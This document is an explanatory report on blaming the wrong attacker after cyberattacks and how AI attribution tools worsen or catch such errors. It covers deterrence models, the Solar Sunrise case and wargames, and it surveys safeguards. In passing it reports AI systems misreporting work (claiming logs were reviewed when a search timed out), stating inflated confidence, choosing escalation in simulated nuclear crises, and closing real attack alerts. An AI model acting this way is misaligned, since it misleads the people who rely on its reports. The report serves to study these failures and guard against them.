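p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

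The expected value of responding is positive only if p is above 0.9. At a stated confidence of 92%, it is 0.92 − 0.72 = +0.2, so responding seems slightly better than doing nothing. But if the true probability is 60%, the expected value is 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0, and responding is much worse for the government than doing nothing.

The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the table, a correct response always gains 1. The costs are invented.

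| Response | Cost of hitting the wrong party | Confidence needed | Expected value at 92% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public protest | 1 | 50% | +0.84 | +0.20 |
| Economic sanctions | 3 | 75% | +0.68 | −0.60 |
| Limited military strike | 9 | 90% | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| Large-scale attack | 99 | 99% | −7.00 | −39.00 |

Overconfidence changes the decision when the threshold for a response lies between the true probability and the stated one. Here that applies only to sanctions and the limited strike, because a protest is worth making even at 60% and a large-scale attack is not worth the risk even at 92%.

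The formula leaves out the option of waiting. If further investigation could settle who was responsible, state A could wait and respond only if B proved guilty. At 92%, this would be worth 0.92 minus the loss from delay, compared with 0.2 for responding at once. Waiting is better unless that loss exceeds 0.72, nearly three-quarters of what a correct response would gain. A government that has time to investigate should usually wait, even if it believes an inflated figure.

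Leaders do not literally calculate like this, and voters may push them to act on weaker evidence. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler gave 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios to choose between. For example, intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. According to Georgia Tech, the public supports a response once certainty reaches about 60%.

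That figure covers diplomatic and economic responses as well as military ones, so it does not mean most people would back an air strike at 60%. In a similar experiment, reported in *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter found that uncertain attribution reduced support for the more severe options. They conclude that uncertainty weakens deterrence but helps limit escalation.

Respondents also gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals. At 50% certainty, they were more willing to retaliate against China than against Britain. This makes sense if wrongly punishing an ally does more harm, but not if respondents simply thought China was more likely to be guilty, because the 50% should already account for that. In a border crisis, state A's public would probably need little evidence to turn against state B.

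International law also sets thresholds, but in one respect they run the opposite way to the table, because the stricter standard of attribution applies to the milder response. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act, short of force, that a state takes in response to another state's breach of the law. It is lawful only if the attribution is correct, and an honest mistake is no excuse. For self-defence, which can involve military force, the attribution need only be reasonable. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a paper by Jeremy Davis, who proposes that states should need stronger proof for more severe responses. The expected values suggest the same.

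### How attackers exploit uncertain blame

The probability of guilt, which has been a fixed number so far, depends in practice partly on how often each suspect attacks, and attackers adjust to the risk of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues model this as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, representing all its evidence about what happened, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom.

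The signal can be wrong in three ways. A false alarm points to an attack that did not happen, as with the Democrats' voter database. A detection failure misses a real attack. For example, Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage from within. Misidentification means attributing an attack to the wrong attacker.

The defender gains y by retaliating against a guilty party and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile if the probability of guilt is at least 1 − y. With y = 0.1, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 0.9, so the threshold is 90%, the same as for a gain of 1 and a loss of 9.

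The main result is that a rise in one attacker's aggression makes all attackers more aggressive, even if they never cooperate or communicate. If group X starts to attack more often, any new attack looks more like the work of X and less like the work of group Y. The defender becomes less likely to retaliate against Y, so Y attacks more often too.

Y can go further and imitate X. The model predicts that attackers will most often imitate those who are aggressive, easy to detect and identify, or easy to copy, so X is a good group to frame if it is already known for attacks on utilities. Baliga and colleagues cite the attack on the Winter Olympics and Russian hackers who used Iranian tools against organisations in the Middle East.

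#### When better detection backfires

Better evidence does not always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Its "Israel" alarm is right 76% of the time and its "Saudi" alarm is always right, so it retaliates after either. It misses a third of each country's attacks.

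Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack. Unfortunately, the attacks it used to miss now set off the "Saudi" alarm, and deterrence unravels:

- If nobody changed their behaviour, the "Saudi" alarm would now be right only 38% of the time. Iran stops retaliating after it.
- Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks set off the "Israel" alarm, whose accuracy falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after that alarm as well.
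- Israel now attacks at every opportunity too.

Iran detects more attacks than before but deters none of them. An AI tool that found more intrusions but often named the wrong group could also fail to deter attacks.

Near-certain evidence can also backfire. Suppose US investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When an alarm goes off and the code is missing, they are more likely to think the alarm is false, so the United States retaliates less often. In the model, North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

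Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators the defender can correctly identify. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same researchers, advises governments to retaliate aggressively when they have the right information and to accept that they cannot respond to every cyberattack.

#### What happens if the defender is overconfident

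The model assumes that the defender knows how reliable its evidence is, but a defender making a confident error does not. In the Iranian example, suppose that Iran wrongly believes the "Saudi" alarm is still always right and keeps retaliating after it. Israel and Saudi Arabia then face the same risks as before, so they attack no more often. But 62% of Iran's retaliation against Saudi Arabia is for attacks that Israel carried out.

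An overconfident defender can therefore preserve deterrence while regularly retaliating against the wrong country. The model also ends when the defender retaliates. It counts a wrongly accused state's counterattack only as part of the loss from a mistake, so it cannot show how far a conflict might escalate. It is better evidence about who has a reason to attack.

### Solar Sunrise

A real case from 1998, which investigators called Solar Sunrise, resembles the crisis between states A and B. Starting on February 1, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US Department of Defense computer systems. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had blocked weapons inspections. The intruders had gone through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq, according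 to the National Security Archive (2023).

Iraq was a natural suspect. On February 18, the FBI told its field offices in a memo, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion*, that the scale and timing of the intrusions had caused major concern at the Department of Defense. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. After about three weeks, investigators identified the culprits as two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager who guided them.

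Accounts differ on how firmly officials blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues write that the investigation initially attributed the attacks to Iraq and that the United States sent "a strike team" to Abu Dhabi, but they don't say what the team was supposed to do. The National Security Archive describes documents that show only a worry that Iraq might be responsible. At the time, The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* listed mischievous teenagers, Saddam Hussein and North Korea among the possible culprits, so the uncertainty was public.

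The case is clear evidence that a wrong suspicion can reach leaders during a crisis. If Baliga and colleagues are right about the team in Abu Dhabi, officials also began to act on that suspicion. But neither account describes a retaliatory attack on Iraq, and the investigators found the teenagers in time.

The circumstances made it easier to wait. The intruders had reached important logistics and accounting systems, but no classified ones, and they had not cut off anyone's water. Some evidence also suggested that the answer was not simple, because Emirnet was only one of many machines the intruders had passed through, including some at universities.

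An AI assistant might have made the mistake worse by counting the timing of the intrusions and Iraq's motive as separate evidence, although both came from the same crisis. It might also have helped investigators correct the mistake sooner by comparing logs from many sites. They would still have needed court orders for some of the records, a legal requirement that slowed the tracing of the intruders.

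### How states usually respond

Governments have mostly answered cyberattacks with restraint. In the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s, hackers stole specifications for US Army helicopters, flight-planning software from the Air Force and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to doubts about who was responsible. Under President Obama, the US government preferred sanctions and indictments to counterattacks, according to The Washington Post. The newspaper also quotes a study of past cyber conflicts by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, who concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them".

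One exception came in 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed hackers working for Hamas. This was apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with immediate military force, but the two sides were already exchanging fire, so the strike did not start a conflict. The United States also declared in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating non-nuclear attack, including a cyberattack.

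The record contains few cases like the one at the water utility, where a destructive attack hits essential services during a crisis between neighbours. It therefore gives more reason to expect restraint after espionage than after sabotage that endangers lives.

#### Wargames and surveys

Wargames can explore situations for which there is little history. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* draws on six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. The US side suffered large cyberattacks, some with "nuclear effects in allied countries", yet no team retaliated for them. In five games, players used cyberweapons only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They often feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

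The organisers had told the players who had attacked them, so doubt about attribution cannot explain the players' restraint, and a confident but wrong attribution might not have changed the result. Schneider suggests other reasons, including that the United States may be strong enough to absorb cyberattacks, or that such attacks may not provoke the same gut reaction as bombs. If American strength is the reason, a smaller state that fears invasion might behave differently. Personality also mattered. In the sixth game, a leader who liked taking risks opened with cyberattacks and then launched a large conventional offensive.

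Members of the public have shown restraint too. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey experiment in which 52% of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred a more aggressive response.

Survey findings differ on what makes people want retaliation. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) found high support for it regardless of how much damage an attack had done. Support fell when attribution was uncertain or people learned of the attack late. Leal and Musgrave, however, found that people chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Economic damage in the billions of dollars led to about the same response as several deaths. The findings may be compatible if people want some retaliation after almost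 any attack but a more severe kind after a deadly one.

If doubt restrains people, as Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest, a tool that replaces "we don't know yet" with "90% confident" removes part of that restraint. The Naval War College games suggest that much of the restraint would remain. But surveys measure what people say about an imagined attack, and the players in the games faced no real voters or casualties, so neither method can establish how much restraint depends on doubt.

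A need to reassure the public could also push leaders towards a visible response. In three US wargames that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes, players faced simultaneous crises at home and abroad. They agreed that recovery at home had to come first, but disagreed over whether the public needed to see sharp retaliation abroad. One player wanted a visible response because nobody would notice a covert or cyber one.

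#### Attribution as a political choice

A technical finding does not by itself commit a government to anything. According to *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* (2020), attribution follows different rules in criminal law, international law and international policy. A prosecutor has to convince a court, while a foreign minister can accuse another state, warn it privately or stay silent. These choices involve several ministries, and often allies, so a public accusation can take months, which gives investigators time to find a mistake.

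Political discretion can also make a wrong attribution more dangerous. Ministers who want peace would demand more evidence, but ministers who already want to strike state B may accept "90% confident" without asking where the figure came from. The AI error might then provide only the justification for an attack they already wanted, and it would be hard to say that the error caused the escalation.

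### When leaders have little time

Restraint in ordinary times may not last in an acute crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations have relieved pressure since the end of the Cold War by giving leaders nonlethal options. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities can provoke the other side and make the situation less stable. Most of the historical evidence for restraint comes from calmer periods.

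Identifying an attacker is hardest when leaders need the answer quickly. War on the Rocks notes that it is difficult to do this quickly and confidently enough to support retaliation. An AI assistant is attractive in this situation because it always has an answer ready, even when the evidence doesn't support one.

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it isn't connected to nuclear weapons. AI tools that help commanders make decisions can speed up a conflict and leave less time to check each judgment. SIPRI warns of automation bias, and adds that even a careful user may be unable to check the output in time if the system is opaque or the data are complex. The wording and layout of an answer can also nudge a leader towards escalation, even when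 the tool has not recommended anything.

SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as working out where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as what another country's leader intends. AI is much better at puzzles. Attribution involves both kinds of question. Finding which server the erasing software contacted is a puzzle, but whether state B ordered the attack as a prelude to war is closer to a mystery.

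The danger is greatest if leaders believe that an attack threatens their ability to fight back. The same satellites and command systems often support both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state might mistake a cyberattack on one of them for the start of a nuclear attack. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes how a third party could exploit this by attacking a state's nuclear command systems under a false flag, leading the victim to conclude that its main rival is preparing a first strike. The wrong attribution would then directly cause the escalation.

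How much time leaders have depends on their weapons and rules. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. France does not have such a policy, and China and India normally store warheads separately from deployed launchers, so SIPRI expects them to need longer to launch. Some states also require more than one person to authorise nuclear use, which gives them another chance to catch an error.

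An attack on a water utility puts much less time pressure on a government. State A's forces can still respond next week, and the utility can repair its pumps without knowing who attacked it. A short delay does little harm, so waiting is the better choice under the decision rule. The argument from short decision times is strong for attacks on nuclear command systems but weak for most attacks on civilian infrastructure, unless leaders take the sabotage as a sign that an invasion is about to begin.

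#### Delegating the decision

Governments can also leave less time to correct a wrong attribution by deciding in advance how they will respond. According to Baliga and colleagues, US policy already lets the head of Cyber Command make many decisions about cyber retaliation with little consultation. In their model, such commitments are useful because attackers hold back if they know that retaliation will follow. But the model also implies that a defender should sometimes commit to retaliating less after attacks whose origin is especially ambiguous. A rule that triggered retaliation whenever an AI tool reported 90% confidence would make no exception for those attacks.

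In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) found a similar temptation in a wargame with 580 players. The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a state in conflict with an equally strong nuclear rival over a disputed region. Some teams learned that they could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither.

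Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Many said the uncertainty made them more cautious. But some tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had been used against it. Under such an order, a false report of a cyberattack could start a nuclear war before anyone corrected it.

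In the more intense of two scenarios, only teams that could hack the rival used nuclear weapons. Of these teams, 21% of those that were not vulnerable themselves did so, as did 11% of those that were. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21% is only about six teams, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the players' written plans fit this pattern, because many teams relied heavily on the hack even though the organisers had described it as uncertain. More than 30% of the teams that had no such hack included one in their plans anyway.

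Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced certainty was more dangerous than uncertainty. This supports the premise that overconfident leaders take more risks, but only by analogy, because the players knew who their rival was and were too sure only of their own weapon.

### Language models in the role of leaders

Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers. SIPRI cites a 2024 study in which models often chose more escalatory options than human participants in fictional crises. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing states in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure. The taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain them.

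These results are a reason not to let a model decide how to respond to an attack, but they do not measure how a mistaken forensic finding affects human leaders. The models in the King's College simulation faced a known opponent, so they had no culprit to identify, and no person had to decide whether to believe them. A model's choices in a fictional crisis also may not match the advice it would give a real government, and the government might not follow that advice.

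A more relevant experiment would give experienced officials the same evidence about an attack and randomly vary the AI's attribution. Some officials would receive the correct attribution and others a wrong one, with a stated confidence of either 60% or 90%, and a control group would receive no AI attribution. Researchers could compare how severe a response each group chose, and whether officials changed their minds when a correction arrived an hour or a day later. Bono's trial with phishing emails had a similar design, but its participants did not have to decide whether to retaliate against another country.

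None of these studies documents a case in which a state escalated a conflict because an AI system blamed the wrong attacker. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments keep many intelligence failures secret. It is even weaker evidence about the future, since agencies have only recently begun to use language models in their assessments. The best-known near miss that SIPRI cites involved older technology. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of a nuclear attack from an automated system, doubted it and chose not to report it.

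## Safeguards and the errors each one catches

A government can't count on every reader of an AI's answer to be as sceptical as Petrov, but it can add checks on what the model writes, how analysts use it, and what the state does with the result. Most checks catch one kind of error well and another hardly at all. The error at the water utility is hard to catch because the assistant found a real match between the erasing software and a group X tool, then concluded too much from it.

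### Links from findings to evidence

A report can cite the log line, file or passage behind each finding. Readers can then spot findings with no support, such as "backup logs reviewed" when the search had timed out. Software can do part of this checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that fetches the cited material, runs a mechanical test if one exists, and passes the remaining claims to a checker that judges whether the source supports them. *Holmes* (2026), an agent that investigates floods of malicious traffic, must include an exact quotation from the evidence in every key item.

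Asking a model for citations doesn't guarantee valid ones. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same records from an Android phone and told them to use nothing else. All three reported all 27 facts that human reviewers had approved. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave valid citations in 168 of the 189 places that needed one, Qwen3-235B in 145 of 189, and the small Llama 3.1 8B in none of 135. The evidence still supported 85 of Llama's 142 claims, so a bad citation does not prove a claim false. Across the three reports, 125 of 547 claims lacked adequate support.

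The main drawback is the time it takes someone to follow the links. Das and colleagues split six reports into 612 claims and checked each claim twice. The two checks gave different results for 118 claims, which the researchers then had to settle. They did not measure how long the work took.

A link is also useless if investigators lose the record it points to. AI agents often cite sources by short labels such as "in-3", which mean nothing without a table that ties each label to a record. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, took 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank and asked other models which records the agents had cited. In 28 cases, it was impossible to tell without the table. Claude Sonnet, which didn't have it, still gave an unsupported answer in 26 of those cases, and 22 of its answers happened to be right. A test that scored only the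 answers would have counted those 22 guesses as successes.

Background mentions, the most common error in Qian's tests, pass a simple citation check because the cited text is in the report. *MEvince* (2026) describes a stricter rule for malware reports. A passage counts as support only if it concerns the malware under analysis, so background and speculation are not enough on their own. If a claim has no valid citations, the system abstains and notes what is missing. The rule still can't show that a source is wrong, so the forged header in Olympic Destroyer would have counted as a valid citation.

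### Checking indicators with ordinary software

Ordinary software can test whether an address has a valid format, whether it appears in the evidence and whether a trusted database lists it. These checks take almost no effort and give the same result every time.

Checks against the original evidence work best for catching invented details. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested how well models found network addresses in disguised code. Gemini reported nonexistent addresses at a rate of 4.8%, while the other models stayed below 0.25%. More than 95% of the invented addresses were the same one, 192.168.17.101, which belongs to a range reserved for private networks. Searching the decoded program for that address would have exposed the error.

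Searching the original file is not enough to check a model's answer, because malware often assembles an address only when it runs. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 634 malicious scripts. Leading models recovered up to 92% of the indicators in plain text, but only 31% to 46% of those that a script built through its own logic. A text search would wrongly reject correct answers in the second group. Decoding tools and extra training raised a small model's precision from 31% to 48%, but more than half of its answers were still wrong.

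A check needs a result between "right" and "wrong". The system in *LCC-LLM* (Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues, 2026) labels each indicator as verified, valid but unverified, or invalid. A server that attackers rented last week may be valid but unverified because no database lists it yet.

Format checks also miss some errors. The software-revision identifier that a model mistook for a file's fingerprint would pass, because both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal characters. Chen and colleagues note that accurate verification typically needs an outside database. None of these checks can establish whether a genuine indicator belongs to the attack in question, so the tool match at the utility would pass them all.

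### Permission to answer "unknown"

A model that has to name a culprit will name one even when the evidence fits several. The obvious remedy is to let it decline to name one. The agent in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), for example, can choose "uncertain" as well as "benign" or "malicious".

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how well models use this permission. They gave five models records of tasks that AI agents had failed and asked which step had introduced the fault. In some pairs of cases, the faulty steps differed but the visible records were identical, so the right answer was "insufficient evidence". The instructions said so. A second version of the instructions also told the models to eliminate alternative explanations before answering. The table shows the results for detailed records.

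| Model | Named a step without enough evidence: basic instructions | Same, after eliminating alternatives | Declined needlessly: basic instructions | Same, after eliminating alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

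The models wrongly named a step when an ambiguous record contained a lot of detail that didn't distinguish the two possibilities. None named a step when the record was sparse. Tracing a software fault differs from naming an attacker, but a long file of TTPs that fits groups X and Y equally well could lead to the same error.

A model's earlier statements also affect whether it declines to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that a confident answer in Gemma's own previous turn made it 32 percentage points less likely to abstain when the evidence was neutral. An assistant that has already attributed an incident to one group may therefore be slow to withdraw that attribution. Investigators can reduce this effect by asking the question again in a new session that does not include the earlier answer.

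Every "unknown" leaves work for a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer a third of the answerable cases under the stricter instructions. Abstention also doesn't prevent errors when nothing in the evidence looks doubtful, such as when planted evidence points clearly to one group.

### Recalibrating on local cases

Organisations can correct a model's confidence figures by checking them against outcomes in their own past cases. If the model assigned 90% confidence to 50 findings and 30 were right, staff should treat its next 90% as about 60%. With 50 findings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

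In a month, a busy team can confirm whether hundreds of alerts were right, but it can do this for only a few attributions. If the utility had checked five attributions and three were right, the plausible range for accuracy would run from 23% to 88%, which is too wide to help a minister.

Recalibration corrects the general level of confidence but does not show which findings are wrong. If the assistant gives every finding 90% confidence and only 60% of them are correct, recalibration lowers them all to 60%, so they still have the same score.

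### Using repeated runs to order human review

In Qian's tests, self-consistency across repeated runs ranked findings better than stated confidence in most cases, so reviewers with little time could start with the answers that changed from run to run.

Reviewers should also check answers that stay the same when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question in each trial. Self-consistency predicted correctness for every model, but only weakly. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science trials, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. These models are old, but a smaller check of newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, suggested the same pattern.

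The order should also depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose an attribution has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would do 100 units of harm, while a decision to block an address has a 50% chance of being wrong and an error would do 1 unit. The expected harm is 10 units for the attribution and 0.5 for the block, so the attribution comes first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

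Some systems take a majority vote instead of sending unstable answers to people. Voting improved detection in *HIDBench* (2026), which tests how well systems find intrusions in computer logs. But in the alert tests by Tsegai and colleagues, a design that ran three investigations and took the majority verdict used 5.5 times as much text as a single pass and missed 31 more attacks. The two designs also searched differently, so voting may not have caused the extra misses.

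### A second model as reviewer

Asking a model to review its work in the same conversation can introduce more errors than it corrects. Tsegai and colleagues tested two such designs. The first corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the second corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In the first design, the model made most of its changes without any new evidence.

AIDA got better results by separating the roles. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict. A second receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A third, the judge, decides or orders more searches, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. The judge corrected 31 verdicts and changed no correct verdict to a wrong one. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the earlier designs.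 It passed 18.4% of all alerts to people, and nearly all of those were real attacks.

The test was easier than it sounds because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. Its advantage may therefore be smaller on other alerts.

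A reviewer that can close alerts can hide real attacks from analysts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a model that checked the alerts of another detection system. It cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts where the data it was given showed part of an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks were removed from the analysts' queue. A safer design would let the reviewer reorder the queue but not delete alerts from it.

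#### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than an independent opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

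*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much such a panel is worth. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, adding a second model to the first adds less than half a vote. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items.

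A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best of the 15 answered 91% correctly.

Suppose the utility's assistant names the right group 60% of the time. When it is right, a second model agrees in 80% of cases. If the second model repeats a wrong name only 10% of the time, agreement raises the probability that the name is right to

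(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 92%

If the second model repeats a wrong name half the time, perhaps because both models drew on the same blog post, its agreement raises the probability that the name is correct to only 71%. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one of the models is wrong.

#### When a model trusts another tool

In many investigations, a language model also reads another program's verdict before giving its own. Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models check such verdicts in *Trusting the Tool*. They used 916 pairs of functions from real software, each with one version that had a security flaw and one that had been repaired. An analysis program supplied notes on each function, and they falsified some of the notes to report either that a flawed function contained the missing safety check (a false assurance) or that a repaired function lacked it (a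 false alarm).

Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the detection of flaws by 11 percentage points for the model DeepSeek-chat and by up to 19 points for others. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model set-ups, and they sometimes raised it because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. In the main test, false assurances barely affected two set-ups that called most functions flawed anyway. In Bono's trial, a false all-clear likewise misled Microsoft's security analysts far more than a false alarm did.

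The models could often have caught the false assurances. DeepSeek-chat disputed only 28% of them during an ordinary review, compared with 80% of false alarms. When asked only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms.

Changing the instructions did not reliably fix this. The table shows how many flawed functions the models detected when the notes contained false assurances.

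| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify, first test | DeepSeek-chat | 64% | 82% |
| Same change, new functions | DeepSeek-chat | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
| Check claims separately and show which ones failed, new functions | DeepSeek-chat | 54% | 66% |
| Same change, new functions | Qwen-plus | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

The first change worked very well on the functions used to select it but mostly failed on new ones, so a buyer should ask whether a vendor tested its instructions on new cases. Separate checking held up better, but it doubles the number of calls to the model and clearly helped only one of the two models. It also needs a source to check against. The code was available in this experiment, but a claim such as "group X works for state B" may have no accessible source.

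### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Analysts can also form their own view before they see the AI's conclusion. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. It is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment, in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

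Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Checking an attribution rarely meets that condition.

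The step also takes time, because the analyst must do the analysis before getting any help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. Analysts cannot do this for 20,000 alerts a day, but an hour's delay is justified for an attribution that may reach ministers.

People can change a recorded judgment for the worse. Everyone in the aircraft test answered before seeing advice, and some still switched to the wrong answer. But if the utility's analyst records "46%" and the assistant then gives "90%", a supervisor can see both figures and ask what evidence accounts for the difference.

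### Competing hypotheses and a second analysis

Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method should counter confirmation bias, because analysts have to assess group Y separately. At the utility, they would see that the matching tool fits X, Y and several other attackers.

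The evidence for the method is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned it with analysts who had not, and the untrained group was slightly more accurate on a probability task. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging works because people make partly different mistakes, so it would help less if the analysts had all read the same AI report first.

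A second team can repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's answer. This can catch false matches, as when Kaspersky's researchers examined Olympic Destroyer and tested whether its matching header was genuine. In Das and colleagues' study, two checks of the same evidence disagreed on almost a fifth of the claims, which also suggests that one careful reading is not enough. But a second analysis at least doubles the labour, and Kaspersky's came about a month after the attack. The second team also needs some evidence or methods of its own, because running the same assistant on the same files will probably produce the same wrong name.

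### Procedures and records

Published attribution procedures make it harder to jump from a single clue to a named culprit. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a framework that separates clusters of activity, temporary threat groups and named attackers. Analysts score the reliability of each source from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. A normally reliable company can therefore get a good reliability score even when an unconfirmed claim on its blog gets a poor credibility score.

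Scores expose weak sources, but people still choose the scores. On a scale where lower numbers mean more credible, a false claim given a 2 instead of a 5 looks well founded. If an AI assistant assigns the scores, they are generated text, just like its statement that it is "90%" confident. Scores also don't reveal when several reports repeat the same source, unless analysts trace each report to its origin.

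A second person can review the written report. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for this, based on 13 guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. One criterion is whether the report states its assumptions and limits. This check would catch a summary that had lost its caveats, but not a false finding written up carefully. The researchers also built a system in which a model applies the checklist.

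Labels for AI contributions show readers which findings may need more checking. A label such as "An AI model proposed group X from public reports, and no analyst has confirmed it" shows a minister what to doubt, whereas "Prepared with AI" is too vague. Labels take seconds to write, but people may stop reading them once every document carries one.

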